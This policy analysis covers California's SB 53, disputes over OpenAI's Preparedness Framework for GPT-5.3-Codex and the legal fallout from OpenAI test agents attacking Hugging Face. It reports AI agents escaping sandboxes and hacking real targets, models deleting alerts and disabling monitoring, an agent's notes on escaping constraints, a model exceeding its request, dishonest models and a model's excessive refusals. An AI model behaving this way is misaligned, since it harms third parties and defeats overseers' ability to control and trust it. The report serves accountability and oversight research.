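A framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of using models internally. The law does not specify how strict any of this must be.

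The ban on misleading statements does not apply to statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that honestly misread its own framework might therefore escape a penalty for claiming to have followed it. But the exception does not cover the duty to follow the framework, so failing to follow it because of an honest misreading could still be a violation.

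The law doesn't require permission or notice before a framework changes, so a company could apparently loosen a rule, release a model under the new version and tell the public up to 30 days later.

A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, for example whether a missing safeguard is one violation or a new one each day. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so The Midas Project could not take OpenAI to court over its accusation.

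### The disputed clause

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity, the level at which a model could automate either attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of serious software flaws. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable. But the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests, so the company could not rule out that capability and applied the rating as a precaution.

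A High rating brings further requirements, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists in a table that pairs risks with safeguards. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the safeguards include protection "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's systems.

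Autonomy appears in the risk column but not in the safeguards column. According to the risk column, a model that can get around OpenAI's monitoring could, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack.

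The Midas Project argued that the High rating alone triggered the misalignment safeguards, but OpenAI argued that they were required only if the model also had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had written in the system card that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it would clarify its intended meaning in future versions. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said that OpenAI had no doubt that it was obeying SB 53 and similar laws.

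The clause applies to OpenAI's internal use of the model, so that use, rather than the public release, would have broken it. OpenAI was already monitoring internal use of its Codex models, but only after the fact. It acknowledged in the card that this monitoring could not prevent harm to a standard "adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document in which the company shows that its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's defence therefore depends mainly on whether the safeguards were required.

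### Testing the two readings

The Midas Project's reading fits the table's layout better. The other safeguards in the same cell apply to every High cybersecurity model, and nothing in the cell suggests that this one is different.

An appendix to the framework also supports this reading. It lists five arguments OpenAI can use to show that it has adequate safeguards against misalignment, and one is that the model lacks autonomous capability. That argument would be almost pointless if the requirement never applied to models without autonomy. It makes more sense if OpenAI must address misalignment for every High cybersecurity model, and can do so by showing that a particular model can't act alone.

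OpenAI's reading fits the table's purpose. The safeguards are meant to address the risks in the neighbouring column, which links the danger of misalignment to autonomy. Elsewhere in the framework, staff are instructed to identify how harm could plausibly occur in a deployment before choosing safeguards. A model that can't work alone for long is much less likely to sabotage its developer.

Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote on X that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for The Midas Project, that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. OpenAI had subpoenaed both Encode and The Midas Project the year before, so neither is neutral, but readers can check the table themselves.

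AI Lab Watch, usually a harsh critic of OpenAI, noticed the ambiguity in April 2025, ten months before the dispute, which is good evidence that OpenAI did not invent it to excuse itself. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch wrote that High cybersecurity capability would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards, that autonomy might be the crucial trigger, and that the framework was "unclear".

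On balance, the text favours The Midas Project, though less clearly than Calvin suggested. OpenAI could easily have avoided the problem by adding the words "if the model has long-range autonomy" to the table before the release, which SB 53 allowed with a short justification. Instead, it explained its intention in a system card. If a court considered that explanation a material change to the framework, OpenAI would have had until about 7 March to publish a modified version.

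### The evidence on autonomy

Even on The Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have met the requirement by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy. The two readings differ most when nobody knows how autonomous a model is, because only The Midas Project's reading then requires OpenAI to apply other safeguards before going ahead.

OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no "robust evaluations" for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests how well models complete tasks on a computer's command line. The spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" on these tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove its claim, since an earlier and weaker model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks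 autonomously.

Several results in the system card suggest considerable autonomy:

- GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI itself wrote that this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- In one simulation the model set off security alarms, found a key in a log file, and used it to enter the monitoring system and delete the alerts. It had been given the role of attacker, so this isn't evidence of bad intentions, but getting around monitoring is one of the abilities the disputed clause is about.
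- A US government testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, observed the model finding new results after "tens of hours of analysis".

Other results support OpenAI. The model failed two of the hardest simulations, in which it had to evade defences or hijack network infrastructure. It also completed none of the multi-stage attacks in a separate test by the security company Irregular. Apollo Research, another outside tester, found low rates of covert deception, but it also found that the model was better at sabotage than earlier ones. Apollo warned that such gains might weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do, which is the kind of argument OpenAI was making about autonomy.

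OpenAI also handled uncertainty about the two abilities differently. It assumed that the model had High hacking ability because it couldn't rule that out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it couldn't reliably measure it. The framework describes any single round of capability testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do. By that standard, OpenAI should have applied the misalignment safeguards until it had a better test. A judge might still accept the company's expert judgement as a reasonable attempt to follow an unclear rule.

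### The attorney general and later complaints

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has not publicly taken a side. In February his office told Nolan that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", including those on AI transparency and safety, but would not confirm or deny any investigation.

Bonta said more by the end of September, telling TheWrap that his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). He also served OpenAI with a subpoena about the Hugging Face attack. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) mentions broader monitoring of the AI industry's compliance with state law. In November Bonta sued OpenAI over models "going rogue" without proper safeguards. As of early December, he is not known to have fined or cleared OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex,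 and no court is known to have ruled on any alleged breach of SB 53.

The Midas Project made a second accusation in September, this time about the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI had published in May to meet legal requirements. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the framework commits OpenAI to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

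The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra gave no tiers. The Midas Project counted at least three violations. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations.

This complaint looks stronger than the first because it doesn't depend on an unclear table. OpenAI could argue that it assigned the tiers internally, but SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. The Preparedness Framework assessments may satisfy that duty for hacking and biological weapons, but The Midas Project says they don't cover loss of control. SB 53 lists a model "evading the control" of its developer as a possible source of catastrophic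 risk. The missing manipulation tier may matter less, since manipulation is not one of the dangers the law lists.

Google faced a related complaint about an upgrade it released to Gemini 3 Deep Think on 12 February 2026. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". Gallagher reports that a spokesperson first said the evaluations of the older Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then said Google had run additional ones.

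A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher inferred, plausibly, that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, but Google had not confirmed it. If the inference is correct, users had the model for seven days before its card was published. Google had taken three times as long to publish a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but under SB 53 even a week's delay could be a violation if Google had not published the required information elsewhere.

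A more clear-cut case occurred before SB 53 took effect. In August 2025, xAI set a 50% limit on its models' dishonesty rate on the MASK test. About a week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. If SB 53 had been in force, a court could have considered whether xAI's framework allowed that exception.

### The size of the fine

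The maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, would be about 0.0001% of OpenAI's reported valuation of $852 billion. For a person with $852,000, that would be a dollar. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, it offered developers working on cyber defence $10 million in free credits (Fortune, 2026), ten times the maximum fine.

Publicity about the accusation does not seem to have hurt OpenAI much either. In March it released another model with High cybersecurity safeguards, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, and it released more powerful models in the summer and autumn. OpenAI had promised in February to clarify the disputed clause. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company was rewriting its safety rules because its models had broken out of a test environment, not because of The Midas Project's complaint.

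A court order could matter far more than the fine. SB 53 provides only for fines, but it preserves remedies under other laws, and California's unfair competition law lets the attorney general ask a judge to stop an unlawful business practice. A judge could forbid OpenAI from using a High cybersecurity model widely among its staff until the required safeguards were in place. Losing its best coding model for even a few weeks would probably cost the company much more than $1 million. The order would have to cover future models, though, because GPT-5.3-Codex would be obsolete long before a trial.

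A ruling would also show developers whether unclear wording in a framework counts against the company. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the state. But they are also reluctant to punish someone for breaking an unclear rule, and OpenAI would benefit from that. If the second principle prevailed, a company could protect itself by writing an unclear framework.

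### Whether the law rewards vague frameworks

Anthropic provides the clearest sign that it does. Its Responsible Scaling Policy contained detailed commitments, but shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a much less detailed Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. According to Gallagher, the new document defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed policy remains voluntary. In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped the voluntary policy's pledge to pause development.

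Anthropic had an understandable reason for separating the two documents. If every published safety plan became legally binding, companies would publish less ambitious plans, or none beyond the legal minimum. A voluntary policy lets a developer try a strict rule and drop it if it works badly. But the public may wrongly assume that the law enforces the detailed commitments as well as the less detailed ones.

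Strict rules also create pressure before any regulator gets involved. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. OpenAI faced a similar temptation with GPT-5.3-Codex, because finding that the model had long-range autonomy would have triggered the safeguards even under the company's own interpretation.

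The incentive to be vague isn't overwhelming. OpenAI's legal framework of May 2026 was specific enough to expose it to the September complaint, and a developer may want to show customers or European regulators that it has serious rules. Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, and John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute both defend SB 53 on the ground that the technology is changing too fast for prescriptive rules. That is a good reason to keep technical limits out of a statute, but someone other than the developer could still write them. Gallagher prefers the model of American accounting, in which an independent body sets the standards and a federal regulator oversees that body.

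In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable and to evaluate the risks of internal use before deploying models widely among staff. If OpenAI wrote both rules into its legal framework, California would have two more promises to enforce, which gives the company an incentive to promise little. The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 won't remove that incentive, because a company that promises less can more easily pass an audit that checks only whether it followed its framework.

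## The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about whether a model could work alone for long enough to carry out something like a cyberattack. Five months after GPT-5.3-Codex was released, some newer OpenAI models carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack when they left their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack a real company. OpenAI and Hugging Face both concluded that the models had been looking for the answers to their test.

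About 700 AI agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days, according to California's court filing, as summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then disclosed it on 16 July 2026, five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer models, datasets or applications. There are no reports of injuries.

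### OpenAI's assurances about testing

California later argued that OpenAI had told the public a much more comforting story about how it tested its models. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contrasts the company's assurances with its alleged conduct:

| OpenAI's assurances, as the state paraphrases them | The state's allegations |
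|---|---|
| Experimental testing took place under strict control and constant oversight | In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems |
| Test environments were strong enough to stop models breaking out | OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable" environment |
| OpenAI monitored its models robustly | OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later |
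| OpenAI applied appropriate safeguards throughout development | OpenAI deliberately left out or removed protections while training and experimenting |

The exact wording of the assurances will matter a great deal in court, because a promise to monitor models is much easier to defend than a promise that they can't escape. OpenAI had also been more candid in some places than the state's paraphrases suggest. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, for example, it conceded that its monitoring of internal use was not an adequate safeguard.

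The allegation that OpenAI removed protections is less serious than it sounds. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI switched off the models' safety filters to measure their hacking ability accurately. With the filters on, the test would partly have measured the filters. OpenAI had also promised the White House in 2023 that it would test its models for cyber risks, so it is hard to fault the company for running such a test. The more serious questions are why the test environment failed and why nobody at OpenAI noticed for days.

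### Why SB 53 did not require a report

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Under the text passed by the California Legislature, an incident is critical only if it involves one of the following:

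- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

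The July attack injured nobody and is not known to have caused close to $1 billion in damage, so only the provision on deception could have applied. That provision excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED therefore overstates the exclusion when it reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

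OpenAI has better arguments against a duty to report. Breaking out of a test environment is not necessarily deception, and searching for test answers does not obviously make a catastrophe more likely. But the law lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among the possible causes of catastrophe, and OpenAI's models had just carried one out.

A later disclosure fits the definition more closely. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did this by deceiving OpenAI, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, the company had to tell the state within 15 days. The public can't easily find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports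 from California's public records law.

Legislators had narrowed the definition before they passed the bill. An analysis for the California Legislature lists an amendment that limited some categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm". An earlier press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what companies would have to report. Under that description, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the attack.

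The narrower version has some merit, because developers may see small failures every week and an office flooded with reports could miss a serious one. But the legislature wrote that it wanted authorities to learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks", and waiting until someone gets hurt is a poor way to achieve that. Wiener told KQED that he still considers the law strong but does not consider the work finished.

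### The states' letter and Alabama's subpoena

With no report due under SB 53, officials turned mainly to consumer-protection law. None of the resulting proceedings is known to have produced a finding against OpenAI by early December 2026:

| Who | First public step | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition of 15 states | Letter to Altman, 3 August | No joint lawsuit |
| Alabama | Subpoena, announced 24 August | No published answer or lawsuit |
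| California | Formal investigation, announced in September | Lawsuit filed 16 November, no ruling |
| FTC | Investigation, confirmed 30 September | Demands for testimony, 26 October |
| Private groups | Lawsuit against OpenAI, 29 September | Separate complaint against five developers, dated 12 November, no ruling |

In the August letter, issued by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), fifteen Republican attorneys general wrote that OpenAI's inability or unwillingness to make its products safe posed "an imminent risk of substantial harm" to their states. They relied on press reports of earlier warning signs. In one, an agent had left notes explaining how future versions of itself could escape OpenAI's constraints. In others, monitoring systems had been disconnected during tests. (The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency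 From OpenAI* lists Alaska among the fifteen, but the letter bears Arkansas's signature.)

The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and protect staff who reported wrongdoing. They also asked it to stop tests that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them in "a controlled and responsible way". Their letter couldn't compel OpenAI to do any of this, but ignoring the request about records carried some risk, because a court can penalise a company that destroys evidence when it has reason to expect a lawsuit.

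The request to stop testing raises a harder problem, because OpenAI needs tests like these to find out how dangerous a model is, and its Preparedness Framework depends on the results. If OpenAI stopped testing but kept training more capable models, it would know less about those models. The states' condition makes the request more sensible, since OpenAI could resume testing once it had a secure place to do so.

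Alabama went further on its own when Attorney General Steve Marshall announced an investigation on 24 August into whether OpenAI had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Marshall called the attack an "AI lab leak".

*Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), from the Alabama Attorney General's Office, contains 16 requests. OpenAI must name everyone involved in the test, describe its safety measures, and produce documents on any other unauthorised intrusions by its models. It must also identify every employee who has ever raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing, and hand over the related documents. Those records could show whether managers ignored warnings. But some employees may have raised concerns in confidence and might not want state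 investigators to have their names.

Seven of the fifteen states have sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, but none is known to have brought a separate case about the Hugging Face attack.

### The FTC's inquiry

An FTC spokesperson confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over the potential safety risks of their products. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported that the inquiry began before 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed the attack. The attack was probably not the original reason for the inquiry, though it gave investigators much more to ask about.

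On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The marketing material matters because the agency is using its power over unfair and deceptive practices. To prove deception, it would have to connect a failure in the laboratory to something a company told its customers. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

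The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the day the company was pitching its planned share sale to investors. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The FTC did not name them, so it is not clear whether any work at OpenAI. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The FTC is not known to have accused Anthropic or OpenAI of breaking the law.

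The agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, distrusts both the companies' products and their warnings about AI. According to Walker, Ferguson has said AI firms are trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would block smaller competitors. That may make him keen to challenge exaggerated safety claims, but it doesn't suggest he wants to set safety standards.

The Trump administration also asked for new promises during the investigation. On 29 September leading AI companies signed a White House pledge to police their own development. Walker described its rules as similar to what the companies were already doing. In October a federal task force that Ferguson co-chairs announced that AI companies must immediately report and fix incidents. This requirement would go much further than SB 53's reporting duty, but Curi mentions no legal basis or penalty for it.

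### California's complaint

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th, according to his office. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court. The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", meaning it believes them but does not claim first-hand knowledge. None of the allegations has yet been proved in court.

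The unfair competition law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law, and fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled people about its testing and endangered them by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

He also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. In his view, governments, businesses and ordinary internet users should not have to pay to protect themselves from the company's experiments. This claim does not require anyone to have read OpenAI's assurances, so it avoids a weakness of the consumer cases. However, OpenAI can argue that most internet users have lost nothing so far, and that a risk of future attacks does not interfere with anyone's rights. The state responds that the Hugging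 Face attack was not an isolated incident, alleging that OpenAI and others have since identified similar attacks by the company's agents on targets including code databases, public information websites, foreign government databases holding health information, and OpenAI's own infrastructure.

The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. Breaking these policies could also violate SB 53 if they include rules in OpenAI's published framework. If they are unpublished procedures, OpenAI never promised the public that it would follow them, but they would still be useful evidence of what precautions it considered necessary.

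OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The incidents may vary widely in seriousness, from a model briefly exceeding its permissions to one attacking another company. No known law required OpenAI to publish them all. The undisclosed incidents would matter most if OpenAI had led people to believe that the 27 were a complete list.

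Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. He alleges that it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) described this as an accusation that the company had obstructed the state's investigations. Large companies often negotiate over documents for longer than the 47 days between the September subpoena and the lawsuit, but the short time does not explain why OpenAI would respond with its own blog posts. The lawsuit gives the state another way to demand internal records and sworn testimony, under a judge's supervision.

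### The remedies and the choice of law

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the allegedly unlawful practices and abate the nuisance, which means removing the danger to the public. A judge could, for example, require secure test environments or constant human monitoring. The state also seeks restitution, the surrender of any profits from the practices, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

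If a judge counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The total could be far higher if the judge counted one violation for every Californian who saw a misleading statement. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than either sum.

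This helps explain why Bonta relied on older laws. The complaint's title page cites the unfair competition law and the state's public-nuisance provision, but not SB 53 or the 2025 restructuring agreement. SB 53 provides only for fines, and its reporting duty excludes most incidents in which nobody is hurt. Bonta could still use SB 53 in the case, because violating it would count as an unlawful business practice. The restructuring agreement would have let him ask a court to enforce OpenAI's promises about its safety committee, but a better committee would not necessarily make the tests secure.

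### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He described an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, including technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a system for recognising when agents act against the company's instructions or goals. OpenAI said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, which seems inconsistent with Bonta's account of the company's answers.

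Some evidence favors OpenAI. It published a detailed report on 26 August and promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. In late September it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly in safety tests, according to Walker. But OpenAI chose what to publish and could leave out the incidents that a regulator would most want to see. Members of Congress had already complained about the narrow access it gave independent investigators.

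The claim that other labs have the same problem is also at least partly right. KQED reported that Anthropic's Mythos model escaped from a closed test system in April. A researcher had asked it to try, but it went further than asked and found a way to the wider internet. METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models during tests, according to Johnson. Walker reported that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of potential security incidents. This would not excuse OpenAI if it misled the public about its own precautions, but it suggests that an order against one company would solve only part of the problem.

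Anthropic has similarly complained about its own treatment, warning investors in the filing for its share sale that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. It is the only company whose executives the FTC has confirmed it wants to question.

Four non-profits have also sued OpenAI, along with other developers: the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated four days before Bonta's lawsuit, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They cite incidents at more than one developer, including a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. The groups rely on the same unfair competition law as Bonta, but private plaintiffs can't collect its civil penalties and must show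 that they lost money or property. Bonta doesn't have to show this, so his case has a better chance of reaching the question of whether OpenAI's tests were safe.

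## Why governments did not punish broken pledges, and how the lapses were used to argue for laws

The attorneys general and the FTC have relied mostly on laws that existed long before AI developers' promises. But the public record shows no sanctions for broken commitments by the White House, which obtained the 2023 pledges, or by the UK and South Korea, which hosted the Seoul summit. Officials have rarely explained why, but their answers to legislators and the timing of events make some explanations more convincing than others.

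### Legal powers and loose wording

Governments imposed no fines because no law allowed them. In July 2025 an MP asked the British government what it was doing to make sure companies honoured the Seoul commitments. Feryal Clark, the junior minister, cited only "ongoing discussions" between UK AISI and the developers (Parallel Parliament). In January she had said that the government would introduce binding requirements for the most powerful models and that these would "build on the voluntary commitments" (Parallel Parliament), which suggests that ministers could not already enforce those commitments.

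But a government doesn't need legal powers to say that a company has broken its word. In May 2024 the House of Commons science committee asked the next government to identify and name the developers that had refused to share models before release despite agreeing to do so at the Bletchley summit, WiredGov reported, but no government has publicly named any.

Governments may have stayed silent partly because the commitments were loosely worded. Google could argue that a late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was still a report, and a minister who accused it of a breach might have lost the argument. But one of the Seoul commitments had a clear deadline: companies promised to publish a safety framework by the February 2025 summit. xAI had published only an unfinished draft by then, and neither host government publicly objected. Clark did not blame vague wording either when she avoided giving a view on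 Google's conduct.

### Politics, access and investment

The change of US administration in January 2025 made enforcement less likely. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit, where the frameworks were due, that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". A year later, House Democrats attacked the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, over the administration's campaign against AI rules in the states and abroad (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*).

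However, the Biden administration had not punished anyone either. It still had four months left in office when William Saunders told the Senate in September 2024 about security flaws that might have breached a commitment the White House had obtained. British politics moved towards regulation instead. Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the most powerful models, but its government said just as little about individual companies.

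UK AISI's dependence on the developers better explains British caution. In its May 2024 report, the Commons science committee was "concerned" by suggestions that the institute could not get unreleased models to test, according to Computer Weekly. More than two years later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that the institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models or disclosure of incidents.

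A minister who publicly criticised Google might therefore have made it harder for UK AISI to test the next Gemini model. No official has given this as a reason, though ministers have cited "commercial and security sensitivities" for refusing to say which companies provide access. The risk may have been smaller than it looked, because Google gave the institute pre-release access to Gemini 3 less than three months after the parliamentarians publicly accused the company of a breach.

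Most of the evidence on investment concerns Britain's delayed AI bill. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that the bill was meant to make the existing voluntary commitments legally binding and to turn UK AISI into an arm's-length body. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it, partly because they feared regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

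By that December the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was telling MPs that the government wanted to "balance growth and safety" and would not predict when it might legislate. According to Westminster Brief's *AI safety*, a record of the debate, the Conservative spokesman argued that the government's uncertainty about its plans was itself bad for business confidence, though he also warned against copying the EU.

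Fear of losing investment helps explain why Britain did not give itself the power to punish a breach. There is less reason to think it explains the silence about Google, because no minister or leaked account has linked that silence to that fear.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The US government has shown that it can act quickly against a developer. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

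The company had just released Fable, a version of its Mythos model with additional safeguards against hacking. Amazon then warned the government that its researchers had found a possible way around them. According to a news report on the website of Rep. Sam Liccardo's office, Anthropic said this warning appeared to have triggered the ban, and disputed how serious the finding was. Liccardo and three other House members, two of them Republicans, wrote to the commerce secretary asking for an explanation.

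Nothing in this account involves a broken pledge. The government seems to have acted because of what the models could do if someone bypassed their safeguards, and it could have done the same to a company that had kept every promise. The evidence for its reasons is limited because it comes from Anthropic rather than a published government decision.

The episode also shows the drawbacks of acting without public standards. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), sent in August by Senator Gillibrand's office, warns that customers may turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" government process can suddenly cut off American ones. It also describes a model that refused so many requests that it was of little use for investigating cyberattacks, and suggests that American developers were becoming too cautious in response to the process. An executive order had set up a pre-release review of advanced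 models that it called voluntary, but in October a Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), concluded that developers now faced something close to a licensing system.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, California's first attempt to regulate the most advanced models, in February 2024. The bill predated Jan Leike's resignation and most of the other complaints, so it did not begin as a response to broken promises. Former staff soon gave its supporters more arguments. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, an analysis of the bill, uses a phrase about "human extinction" from the right-to-warn letter of June 2024. In August, after OpenAI came out against the bill, Daniel Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote to California's leaders that they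 had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely and honestly.

SB 1047 would have relied much less on trusting developers. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk and required them to hire independent auditors. If a model caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, its developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of what it spent on computing power to train the model, and up to 30% for repeat offences.

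Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and did not argue that voluntary commitments were enough. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost rather than the risk of their uses, which could give the public "a false sense of security". He then asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach.

In 2025 Wiener introduced another bill, SB 53, which at first was mainly about whistleblowers. Its sponsors, including Encode, complained that AI companies' non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements could stop employees from taking safety concerns to the government. This was much like the complaint about OpenAI's exit papers. But in the passage quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the sponsors accuse no company by name and mention OpenAI only as one of four companies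 that already had an internal process for raising concerns. The final law protects some safety staff from such agreements and requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel.

That summer Wiener amended his bill to require developers to publish safety frameworks and reports. The news article *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports* linked the change to Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's decision not to publish one for GPT-4.1. (The article says Google took months, which is true only of its longest report.) The final text sets a deadline, which the Seoul commitments lacked, so a developer that repeated Google's delay today would risk a fine.

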